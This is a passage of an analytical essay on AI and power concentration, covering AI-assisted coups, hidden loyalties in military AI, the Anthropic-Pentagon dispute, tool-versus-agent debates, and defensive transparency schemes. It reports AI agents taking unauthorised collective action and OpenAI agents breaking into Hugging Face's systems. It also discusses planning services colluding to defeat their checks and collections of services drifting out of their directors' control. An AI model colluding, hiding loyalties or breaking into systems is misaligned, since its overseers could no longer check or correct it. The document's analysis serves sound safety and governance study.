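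A plotter may not need to replace many soldiers, however. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene, and Kapp took Berlin with one brigade. He failed because civilians refused to work for him. AI could do the work of the ministries and the central bank long before robots could drive the trams or repair the power lines. A few thousand loyal soldiers and an automated civil service might therefore hold a capital for longer than Kapp did, though a strike by people with physical jobs could still cause serious trouble.

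An executive coup needs even less force, because it begins with powers the leader already has. Many governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax office has the right to audit anyone but can examine only one taxpayer in 200 each year. With cheap AI, it could audit every journalist and opposition donor, and each audit would be legal. Forethought also compares AI to oil. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less need to keep its citizens prosperous, and the citizens lose some of their power to resist it.

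### Amodei's four instruments

Amodei lists four uses of AI that worry him most as means of seizing or keeping power:

- Fully autonomous weapons. Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat other armies and also follow every citizen at home.
- Surveillance. AI could read all electronic communications and make a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so.
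- Propaganda. An AI companion that knew someone for years could gradually change their opinions.
- Strategic decision-making. A "virtual Bismarck" could advise a leader on diplomacy, military strategy and the economy, and on how best to use the other three.

Drones, surveillance and strategic advice would replace soldiers, informers and advisers. Propaganda would instead make people willing to cooperate, which would reduce a ruler's need to replace them. It is also the least certain of the four. Amodei points to people who have developed delusions or romantic attachments while using chatbots, and expects that much stronger systems could "essentially" brainwash many people, perhaps most. These cases show that a chatbot can strongly affect some users, but not that a government could choose the effect or produce it in a whole population.

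He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, which already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. Their laws and customs normally stop armies and intelligence agencies from turning on citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these protections. He then lists undemocratic countries with large data centres, which their governments could seize from the companies that run them, and finally AI companies, including his own. Companies have the models and the expertise, but because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, much of what they would have to do would be illegal or very suspicious.

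Amodei still wants democracies to have powerful military AI, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes his proposed limit, which is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His company sells AI to governments, so he has a commercial interest in where that limit is set.

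### Proposed safeguards

The safeguards in Forethought's study are meant to work together. Rules define what AI may do, technical measures make the rules hard to evade, and a wider distribution of power makes it more likely that someone can enforce them.

| Danger | Proposed rules | Ways to enforce them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty to one leader | AI follows the law, and no one person commands enough military AI for a coup | Several officers approve large operations, courts can veto them, and the weapons have a separate off-switch |
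| Hidden loyalties | AI refuses to help insert them, and armies use AI from several independent developers | Outside auditors examine the models, training data and code, and different teams control different stages of development |
| Exclusive access | Developers share strategic AI widely, and share dangerous capabilities with several overseers | Developers disclose what their internal models can do, and outsiders review records of how people use them |

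Security at AI companies usually aims to keep outsiders out, but preventing a coup also requires guarding against the chief executive. One method is to calculate a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as training ends and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If anyone alters the model later, its fingerprint will no longer match. This check does not detect a loyalty that someone inserted during training, so auditors have to examine the training as well. Davidson and his co-authors also suggest that AI could alert independent people when someone asks it to help with a coup. More tentatively, they consider a rule that autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens.

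They advise governments not to merge AI development into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other dangers. A single project might be more secure and would have less reason to rush. But nobody outside it would have good enough AI to check its work, and one hidden loyalty could end up in every system the government used.

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might cancel the safeguards first. One reply is that this would alarm other powerful people, who could resist. Many leaders would also probably seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared, so safeguards could prevent attempts by making those opportunities rare. And a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own.

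### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, the people who supply the AI will be among those who can still refuse. In 2026 the US government punished a supplier for refusing.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use the company's Claude models for "any lawful purpose", according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using the models for fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not dictate how the military operates. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he agreed that the military should make operational decisions, and that the bans covered only broad areas of use.

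In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it had usually kept for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The label stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label in March, and in August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

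The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It ruled two to one that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to block tasks the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 20 November Morse thought the full court would probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

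Each side's concern resembles one in Forethought's study. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would let a government control its citizens with the help of very few people. The judges were concerned about a developer keeping some control over military AI after selling it, and such control is also what makes hidden loyalties dangerous. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, but a general may not want a supplier to have that control even if the supplier is honest about it.

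The dispute also tests the claim that governments cannot change a supplier's terms on their own. The Pentagon did not change Anthropic's terms, but it could stop buying from Anthropic and make its contractors do the same. One company's refusal may therefore cause delay, but it will have little lasting effect if a competitor accepts the work, unless the legislature writes the limits into law. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited reporting that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

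## Would the people in charge keep control of the services they direct?

The people who direct a collection of AI services, whether they are a cabinet, a company or the leader of a coup, hold power only while they keep directing it. If they hand over one decision after another, the services will end up determining the plans, the timing and perhaps the aims. The result would resemble Bostrom's takeover scenario, except that the AI would not have had to escape human control, because people would have handed it over.

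### Why tools might turn into agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He thought developers could nearly always build a "tool" that worked out the best action without carrying it out, and that such a tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

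Bostrom replied in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* that leaving out the last step would not remove the danger, because finding the best action can itself require a very powerful search. The search might return a plan that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody wanted, and a user might carry it out without fully understanding it. A sophisticated program might also plan how to search, and find that more computing power would help or that an interruption would hurt. He even thought an openly agent-like design could be more predictable, since its designers could keep the system's values separate from its beliefs and so foresee roughly what it would try to bring about.

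*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler argument. Suppose a cabinet asks a planning service how best to use the cabinet's money, energy and staff. The service is itself one of the cabinet's resources, perhaps the most capable one, so the best plan may be to put the service in charge. It could recommend this without any desire for power, and the advice may even be good.

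The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will choose agents even if tools are safer. His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process speeds up when one step gets faster. If a person causes half the delay in each of a trading system's decisions, making everything else instantaneous would only double the system's speed. To go faster than that, the firm has to remove the person. The person's share of the remaining delay also grows as the machines improve.

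People can also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

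Chess has a fixed aim, however, whereas a cabinet choosing between missile defences and a trade agreement is partly deciding what it wants. The chess example is therefore good evidence about handing over the choice of means, but weaker evidence about handing over the choice of ends.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better. Suppose a sensor works down to some depth and fails below it, and a service has to find the limit among 1,024 possible depths. It needs about a thousand tests if it must list them all in advance, but only ten if it can choose each test after seeing the last result, because it can then halve the range every time. Gwern applies this to many other choices, such as which training examples to study, how long to think about a question and how to design a neural network. He adds that once an agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it can always match a tool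 by only answering questions.

Most of these choices take place inside a task. A service that picks its own sensor tests is a small agent, but it stops choosing when it returns its results. The learning argument is a good reason to expect many agents among the services, as Drexler accepts, but a much weaker reason to expect people to let those agents set the aims of a whole project.

Training an AI without having it take actions does not guarantee that the result will be a tool either. Gwern had thought the danger of tools containing planners was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model that learned only by predicting text, could imitate agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that AI tends to become more driven as developers train it to be more effective. It also points out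 that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them.

Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and would be unlikely to use a theory of safe agents even if one existed. He proposed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. But a head of state who wants an agent may control the people who would enforce those measures.

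### Speed for tactics, quality for strategy

Drexler answers the economic argument in section 27 of his 2019 report. He agrees that people will hand over decisions that depend on speed, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares. Strategy is different because it guides action over a long time, so an extra day of thought does little harm compared with the harm a bad choice can do. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, so people can use its ability and still make the choice themselves.

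Emergencies need not change this. Officials have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, yet it allows an overwhelming response at very short notice. A leader under pressure could choose by instinct from a list of good options. Leaders could also approve a strategy in advance that gives the services wide freedom in extraordinary circumstances. Drexler expects few events to require a completely new strategy faster than people can think, especially if they have had excellent advice beforehand. He concludes that senior decision-makers will probably keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", because handing over decisions at ever higher levels would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

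Gwern's argument and Drexler's reply can both be put into one formula. If the machines and people in a process take turns, removing the people makes it faster by this factor:

gain = (time for the work + time for human decisions) / time for the work

The times in the table are invented, but they show how much the gain can vary.

| Process | The work itself | Human decisions | Gain from removing people |
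| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responding to a cyberattack | 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 61 times as fast |
| Building a sensor network | 6 years | 60 days | 1.03 times as fast |
| One round of AI research | 4 weeks | 1 week | 1.25 times as fast |
| One round of AI research, after AI speeds up the work | 1 day | 1 week | 8 times as fast |

The first two rows support Drexler. A state would gain enormously by keeping people out of its cyber defences, but almost nothing by keeping them out of its sensor project. The last two rows fit his view less well, because the pressure to remove people from research grows as the research gets faster. If people guided research from outside its fastest loops, as he proposes, they would not delay it. But if each round takes a day and managers review the work weekly without stopping it, seven rounds will pass between reviews.

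People may also keep less choice than they seem to. If planning services evaluate 10,000 plans and show the cabinet three, the services have already ruled out 9,997. The cabinet could ask to see more, but it could not read them all.

Drexler discusses one way such a list could go wrong. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to the client and has a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, while plan B is worth 6 and has a 90 per cent chance. A service optimised for overall results would favour B, which has an expected value of 5.4 against 4 for A. It would also score higher if it persuaded the client to accept its plan. Drexler proposes optimising each plan for how well it would work if the client accepted it. By that standard A is better, and the service gains nothing from persuasion.

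He doubts that the market will reward this. If developers compete for customers, the best-selling services will be those whose advice people like, and the most appealing advice is often harmful, just as the most eye-catching news is often false. A cabinet choosing among three planning services might come to prefer the one whose advice it already agreed with, and its decisions would get worse even though it kept the right to make them.

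### Would the services stay separate?

Drexler's answer assumes that a strategic planner's plans will go to people. In the comments on Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of the report, Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, asked why someone couldn't connect the planner to a program that carries out plans and give that program access to the internet and all the other services. He imagined asking the planner to cure cancer. Although this task is bounded, the plan could still involve deceiving people or even killing everyone. A person could read the plan and reject it, but a developer in a hurry might remove the part that makes plans readable.

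Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. They should be easier to notice there, and inspecting plans might become normal practice. But he conceded that the distinction "does not clearly solve any major problem".

Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, read section 27 as meaning that senior leaders would have a planning service powerful enough to produce dangerously broad plans, and would restrict who could use it. This restriction works only if fairly responsible organisations develop such services well before anyone else has something equally powerful. McCluskey thought this plausible, but one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. Relying on the restriction is even more worrying for the question of control, because the people who hold the service are the ones most able to remove it.

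Shah expects integrated systems to outperform collections of services. After exchanging emails with Drexler, he divided their disagreement into two questions, one of which was whether systems will be modular. Shah expected modular systems to arrive first for any given task, and integrated ones to replace them gradually as developers got more data and computing power. Drexler thought this was mistaken, arguing that integrated agents look simpler only because the people who imagine them don't ask how the machinery inside works.

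Shah and Drexler disagreed less about whether integrated systems would pursue long-term goals of their own. Shah thought it reasonable to expect such systems to specialise in bounded tasks and not search for long-term plans. He still worried about "inner optimizers", systems that pursue goals that arose during training and that nobody chose. He also thought Drexler had not dealt with systems that learn or plan while in use. The AI agents of 2026, which can plan and keep notes over hours of work, are closer to what Shah had in mind than to the translation services in Drexler's examples.

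If Shah is right about integration, the directors would lose some of their ability to check the work even if the system had no goals of its own. In the submarine project, the research service sends its results to the design service, and an auditor can read what passes between them. The ministry can also replace either service. If a single system does both jobs, the auditor may have nothing to read until the design is finished.

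In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Writing his comments, for example, required him to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, so he could not see how to divide the task between one service that understood the ideas and another that wrote the essay. Developers could let the modules and their connections emerge from training, but then people might not understand what each module did.

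Ngo also asked who would combine the services. An overseer that could assign any service to any part of any task would need to understand the world broadly and follow complicated plans for a long time. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to achieve them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services, in which case they disagreed only about whether such an overseer could compete. In the submarine project, ministry officials do this job. Automating it would save only a small part of the six years and would let one system redirect all the other services.

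In Ngo's best-known example, one AI gives a chief executive strategic advice and another carries it out, and the executive cannot improve on the work of either. The company then has no reason to keep the executive. It combines its narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and perhaps gives the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

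The example fits companies better than governments. Shareholders employ a chief executive to make money and can dismiss one who makes less than a machine would. This is Drexler's own exception, in which more powerful people force a decision-maker out. Ministers do not usually hold office because they are the best available planners, so they would not lose office just because machines gave better advice. A rival state could still pressure them if it gained a real advantage by letting machines decide. The formula suggests that this would happen first in cyber conflict and AI research, and much later in projects that depend on factories.

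Ngo still thought services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly all of them. He also thought a collection of services was significantly less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe. But he expected unified agents to overtake the collection eventually, and he did not trust governments to agree on a ban.

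### Could the services work together against their directors?

Directors who do not fully trust any one service can have others check it. The checks fail if the services collude, for instance if the services checking a plan agree to overlook that it is deceptive. In section 20 of his report, Drexler argues that such collusion would be fragile, and he lists conditions that make it easier or harder.

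| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
| --- | --- |
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | A single refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and objectives | They have different histories and opposing objectives |
| They interact repeatedly and can all see what the others do | Each makes one decision and cannot see most of the others' actions |
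| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

He thinks good design leads to the right-hand column anyway, since clients already benefit when services compete and criticise one another. Clients can also use fixed copies that remember nothing between problems, and give each copy only the information its task requires.

The benefit of using several critics depends heavily on how different they are. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive plan, and each has a 30 per cent chance of exposing it. If their chances are independent, the plan gets past all ten with probability 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If the critics are copies of one model and read the same documents, they may all miss the same thing even without colluding, and the plan's chance of getting past all ten could be close to 70 per cent.

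Drexler wrote section 20 about systems that answer questions. Agents that work together on a long project need to remember what they have done and tell one another about it, which moves them towards the left-hand column. Using one model in every role is also cheaper and simpler than buying from several developers. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many AI agents had taken part in unauthorised collective action. This finding does not refute Drexler, who claims only that people can prevent collusion if they set up the right conditions, but it does show that developers cannot assume those conditions are in place.

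Services might also begin to behave collectively like an agent without any agreement among them. Drexler warns of this in section 14.8, arguing that there is no sharp line between agents and non-agents, or between a system that pursues a goal and one that merely reacts in ways shaped by selection. He therefore wants engineers to study how to build stable and transparent collections of services, and other researchers to study those collections as if they were agents and look for unintended behaviour.

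Section 19 of the report describes how this might start. Drexler calls tendencies of a whole system that come from local incentives "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light. People keep software that they find useful, and a service that earns money gets more computers. The collection then tends to survive and gain resources, although no part of it has that aim. He compares it to the world economy, which grows without having a will.

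A ministry could create a harmful tropism by accident if it renewed its contracts with the planning services whose forecasts proved most accurate. Plans that rely on other AI services may be easier to forecast than plans that rely on people, because people take holidays and change their minds. After ten rounds of renewals, the remaining planning services might recommend more automation for almost every problem. None of them would have had the goal of reducing the role of people, and an auditor who examined each one separately would find nothing wrong.

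Drexler thinks it is especially hard to deal with people who deliberately build adaptable agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), he wrote that dangerous agents might emerge "perhaps unavoidably". He argues that people could stay in charge if they chose suitable designs and kept to them, but his model doesn't guarantee that they will.

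### How much AI companies have handed over

AI companies have gone furthest in handing work to AI, and two of them published evidence in September 2026. Anthropic reported, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and the company has an interest in how capable its products appear. Humans still supervised the work that Claude led.

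OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Both statements are the company's account of itself. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

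Both accounts fit Drexler's expectation that people will hand over the execution and keep the direction. They also fit Ngo's expectation that competitive pressure will shrink the human share, and Anthropic's figures suggest that it can shrink quickly. The index can't be used to determine who is right, because it measures who leads the work, not who decides which work to do. People could still choose every aim if Claude led all of Anthropic's research, and they could lose their influence over the aims when Claude led only a quarter of the work, if they had begun choosing from lists that Claude wrote.

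Approval records would not settle the question either. If managers accept all 1,000 recommendations, the advice may be excellent, or the managers may have stopped reading it. A company could find out by planting 50 seriously flawed recommendations among the real ones. Rejecting 45 of them would show that the managers still exercise judgement, while rejecting only three would show that their approval was a weak safeguard against bad advice. According to Gwern, people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, which is a reason to expect the number rejected to fall over time.

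### Authority without influence

People could also lose control much more slowly than in any of these cases, without anyone giving an AI system formal authority. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that steady improvements in AI could leave people with little influence over their own societies, even if no AI system ever set out to take power.

They begin with the reasons why institutions serve people. Some are explicit, such as elections, laws and the freedom to buy from somebody else. But institutions also serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This need gives people influence that doesn't depend on a constitution. Once AI can do most of these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions that rely on people will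 tend to lose to those that don't, and this influence will fade.

Losses of control in one area can cause losses in another. A company that earns most of its money with AI can spend some of it lobbying for laws that favour automation. If people get most of their news and companionship from AI, they may come to see those laws as natural. Each step may be legal, and most people may welcome it at the time, because the services are better than what they replace.

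In the first year, ministers in the state with AI services might read forty pages on each plan, argue about it and send a third of the plans back. By the tenth year, the services' forecasts might have been better than the ministers' so often that sending a plan back looks irresponsible. The ministers would still sign every budget, and the law would give them the final decision. But the services would describe the problem, write the options, predict the results and report what happened afterwards, so a minister who disagreed would have no independent information to rely on.

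Unlike the limit set by human attention, this problem would not be solved by hiring more officials. The new officials would depend on the same forecasts and have the same trouble justifying a different view.

One reply is that faithful services would help people keep control. A cabinet could ask them how its influence was declining and how to recover it. This works reasonably well for a single cabinet whose services are honest and whose rivals are not close behind. It works less well for competing states, because each might understand the danger and still be unwilling to slow down alone. Treaties could help, but the states would have to agree to them while people still had enough influence to enforce them.

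People would not all lose influence at the same rate. Citizens who depend on wages and votes would probably lose it first, since the directors would still own the services or command them by law. Gradual disempowerment could therefore look for a time like the concentration of power among a few people. Whether the directors also lost influence would depend on whether they still understood the choices they faced.

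*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how several pressures could combine, but past cases cannot show how strong they would be, because no earlier technology could replace people in nearly every role. Societies have also changed direction before, when enough people disliked the results. Reversing course would be easiest while people could still do the work themselves. If a country had run its tax office, hospitals and power grid with AI services for twenty years, its ministers would still have the legal right to switch them off, but there might be nobody who knew how to run the country without them.

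## Could AI-enabled defence stop anyone from gaining dominance?

A lead in AI is decisive only if the other side cannot defend itself. With strong enough defences, it would matter less who had the best services or whether the owners still controlled them. In section 32 of his 2019 report, Drexler proposes using AI services to build such defences before anyone can attack.

His main concern in that section is AI agents with goals that people do not share. He argues that a well-prepared world could live alongside such superintelligent agents because they could not overpower it. If the defenders had AI of the same quality, an agent's supercapabilities would not amount to superpowers. But he wants the defences to hold whatever "unaligned or hostile actors" prefer, and a hostile actor could also be an ambitious state or company.

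### Building defences before the threat

People already rely on defensive services such as police, military intelligence and arms control. Drexler would use AI to strengthen them in four ways.

Drexler would begin with simulations in which some AI services, the "red team", invent attacks while others, the "blue team", design defences. The simulations would favour the attackers by making their methods work better than they really would, but would give the defenders far more equipment. A defence would pass only if it still won by a wide margin. Drexler wants this search for attacks and defences to come close, at least on paper, to what Bostrom calls "technological completion". The designers would then know nearly every important weapon or defence that anyone could ever build.

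Governments would next deploy the defences that passed, before anyone had the weapons they were meant to stop. Surveillance would then continue, focused on physical things such as factories and laboratories, to establish an upper limit on the harm an untrusted actor could do. If a factory has machines for at most 2,000 drones a month, an inspector can plan for that number without knowing what the owner intends. Finally, security forces would need the means to block an attack or remove the equipment for one. Crude measures might require strict limits on what people can own, but Drexler expects well-designed measures to be milder.

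| Part | Threat it addresses | What has to come first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing attacks and defences | Weapons and methods that nobody has thought of | AI services good enough to design both |
| Early deployment | A sudden attack by the first actor with a dangerous new capability | Tested designs, factories and time to build |
| Physical surveillance | A secret build-up of weapons or robots | Test results that show which signs matter |
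| Physical security measures | An attack that someone is preparing or has begun | Deployed equipment and information from surveillance |

The plan depends on defenders having enough time. Suppose testing takes one year and building takes four, and a hostile group will have a dangerous weapon in six years. The defenders would finish with a year to spare. If AI made all design work ten times as fast, they would finish testing in about five weeks but would still need four years to build. A group whose weapon was a computer virus, which needs no factory, might then be ready in seven months.

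Drexler assumes that nobody will oppose the preparations. This is reasonable if the threat is a future AI agent, since an agent that does not exist yet cannot interfere. But rival states would see the preparations and could respond. The first actor able to build such defences would also probably be the one closest to a decisive strategic advantage, so the plan requires it to choose everyone's safety over its own dominance.

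He compares his plan with a more familiar proposal, in which an AI agent with good values takes control of the world. He thinks people couldn't agree on the values or trust the agent. An attempt to take control would also probably provoke powerful actors into attacking first. A state that tried to dominate the world through its AI services would face the same risk of attack.

### Showing some things and hiding others

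Surveillance creates its own danger, because an inspector who can see everything in a rival's laboratory can also steal its designs or choose targets. Drexler's later answer, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is structured transparency, in which the parties negotiate which facts each will reveal and use technical tools to protect the rest. These tools include automatic redaction, limits on the number and kind of questions, time windows for access, and records that open only if several parties give permission.

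Suppose two states each want to know whether the other is training a model above an agreed size. Each lets a monitoring system into its data centres that reports only yes or no to that question, once a month. Twelve such reports have at most 2^12, or 4,096, possible combinations, far too few to reveal the billions of numbers that make up a model. After a yes, inspectors can open the full records only if both governments and a neutral third party agree. Another AI system could search trade data for signs of a hidden data centre, with rules on what it may report.

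Both states would still have to trust the monitoring system, and it could not answer questions about a site that nobody had found. Drexler expects confidence to grow gradually, which fits with states starting with questions where cheating would do little harm. He accepts that stability may be possible without verification, as nuclear deterrence has shown, but he considers deterrence fragile.

### How much would a state gain by winning?

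Defences are easier to maintain if fewer actors want to break them, and Drexler expects abundance to weaken the motive for conquest. His logarithmic argument looks even stronger if losing a race does serious damage, a possibility the earlier example left out.

Take the world's present resources as 1 unit, and suppose AI could increase them to 1,000. A state that shares equally with its rival gets 500. If it races instead, it gets 900 if it wins, but only 0.1 if it loses, because the war has ruined it. The 500 and 900 match Drexler's shares of 50 and 90 per cent, while the 0.1 is an added assumption. With a chance p of winning, racing is better than sharing if

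p × ln 900 + (1 − p) × ln 0.1 > ln 500

The three logarithms are about 6.80, −2.30 and 6.21. Solving for p gives 8.52/9.10, so racing is better only if the chance of winning exceeds about 94 per cent. The exact size of the loss makes little difference. If the loser kept only 0.001, the threshold would be 96 per cent.

The assumption about value matters much more. If every unit of resources were worth the same, however rich the state already was, a 56 per cent chance would be enough. The result also changes for a leader who cares about rank. Such a leader might value coming first as much as three doublings of the state's resources, and consider coming second as bad as losing the same amount.

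Security also affects the choice between sharing and racing, because a rival might break an agreement to share. If there is a chance q that the rival does this and attacks, leaving the state with 0.1, the minimum chance of winning that makes racing worthwhile falls to 0.94 × (1 − q).

| What the state values or fears | Racing is better if the chance of winning exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| Resources, with every unit worth the same | 56% |
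| Resources, with every doubling worth the same | 94% |
| The same, and rank is worth 3 doublings | 80% |
| The same, and rank is worth 14 doublings | 64% |
| No concern for rank, but a 10% chance of betrayal | 84% |
| No concern for rank, but a 30% chance of betrayal | 65% |
| No concern for rank, but a 50% chance of betrayal | 47% |

Two states that each had a 50 per cent chance of winning would do better to share unless each thought the chance of betrayal was above about 47 per cent. A state that put its chance of winning at 80 per cent would race if it thought the chance of betrayal was above about 14 per cent. Its leaders would act on these estimates even if both were wrong.

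Fear can therefore cause a race even when both sides would be far richer without one. Drexler makes the same point without the numbers, writing that a neighbour's wealth threatens a state only if the neighbour uses it against that state. This is why he combines the argument from abundance with transparency, which could reduce the fear of betrayal, and defences, which would reduce the attacker's chance of winning.

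### Who would run the defences?

A government that can check every factory for hidden weapons can use the same cameras and records to find its opponents. Whoever ran the surveillance might use it to hold on to power, much as a leader with obedient AI could at home. Drexler would reply that the surveillance he proposes measures physical capabilities and need not record opinions, and that structured transparency can require several parties to approve a search.

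How well this reply works depends on how small a workshop could make a dangerous weapon. If a weapon needs a large factory, inspectors can check a few thousand sites and leave everyone else alone. But if someone could make a deadly virus in a spare room, inspectors would have to watch spare rooms, and a promise to look only at physical things would protect very little privacy. Drexler calls the security services he has in mind "impartial" but deliberately sets aside how people with different interests would create them. He acknowledges that the idea raises deep constitutional and legal questions that his short analysis cannot explore.

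A related objection is that a worldwide defence system might itself be a singleton, and so give its operators the dominance it was meant to prevent. If one central command could stop every attack, nobody could remove its leaders by force. They could call a strike or a tax revolt a threat, and use the system to control much more than security.

One possible reply is that a singleton does not have to be a tyranny, and agreed rules could limit the defence system to stopping attacks. But a bad singleton might last forever, so the rules would have to be right from the start. Another possible reply is to avoid a single command. If ten states each had defences that the other nine could not break, none would be dominant. This would prevent world conquest, but it would also protect a dictator from any foreign army.

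The objection is therefore strong against one global system under one command, but much weaker against separate national defences. But separate defences would not protect all countries equally, because poorer ones would have to buy theirs from the states they feared.

### Preparation that looks like attack

Rivals may also mistake defensive preparations for plans to attack. A red team that invents thousands of attacks has produced a library of weapon designs. A missile shield protects cities, but it also makes a first strike safer for the state that owns it. Drexler recognises this problem, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. One state arms itself out of fear, its neighbour arms in response, and both end up less safe.

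He replies that AI could help states deploy defences quickly, together, and in forms that others can verify as defensive. Vaccines and more secure operating systems are easy to verify as defensive because they are hard to use against anyone, so a state could share them with its rivals and be safer as a result. Missile interceptors and armed drones are harder cases. States could introduce them in equal steps, with inspections before each step, but they would have to agree on what counted as equal.

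Drexler does not think governments have to agree on any of this yet. Analysts can prepare detailed plans while official policy remains competitive, so that leaders have an alternative if the competition becomes too frightening. He thinks that building up military force could also help, if a state used it to persuade rivals that cooperation was in their interest. He cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a warning, which describes what will happen anyway, and a threat, which promises a punishment. But a rival that sees new missiles next door may not believe they are only a warning.

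### If attack stays cheaper

Defence may take more resources than attack, because a defender has to protect every power station while an attacker can choose which one to hit. Suppose that stopping an attack takes ten times the resources of launching it, and that both sides use everything they have. If the attacker has 1 per cent of the total resources, the defenders need 10 per cent to stop it and have 99 per cent. If the attacker has 20 per cent, they need 200 per cent and have 80 per cent. The defenders can stop everything only if the attacker has at most one eleventh of the total.

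This simple model favours the defenders because it assumes that they know where each attack will come. Still, it shows that Drexler's plan can work against a lone AI agent or a criminal group even when attacking takes few resources, because such attackers would have a tiny share of the total. Drexler relies on this advantage when he writes that a civilisation could devote enormous resources to its security. The plan is less convincing against a state with a fifth of the world's economy, unless AI greatly reduces the resources needed for defence. If stopping an attack took only half the resources needed to launch it, defenders with just over a third of the total could hold out.

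Software is the best candidate for such a change. Drexler points out that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security, and he expects AI to write more code with proofs that a computer can check. A proof could rule out whole classes of attack for good, so the defender would not have to counter each new attempt separately. But it covers only the properties that someone has stated and proved, so it would not stop an attacker who bribed an administrator or tampered with a chip. Replacing old software also takes time, and Epoch's Firefox tests showed that AI could help attackers exploit the delay.

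### Steps taken by December 2026

Governments and AI companies took several steps in 2026 that resemble parts of Drexler's plan. Most concern transparency, and none puts in place the physical defences he describes.

The closest match to structured transparency is letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic began in October with six employees of the evaluation organisation METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions,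 which METR may question in public.

METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which directly affects how fast a lead could grow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. This protected the secrets, as structured transparency should, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

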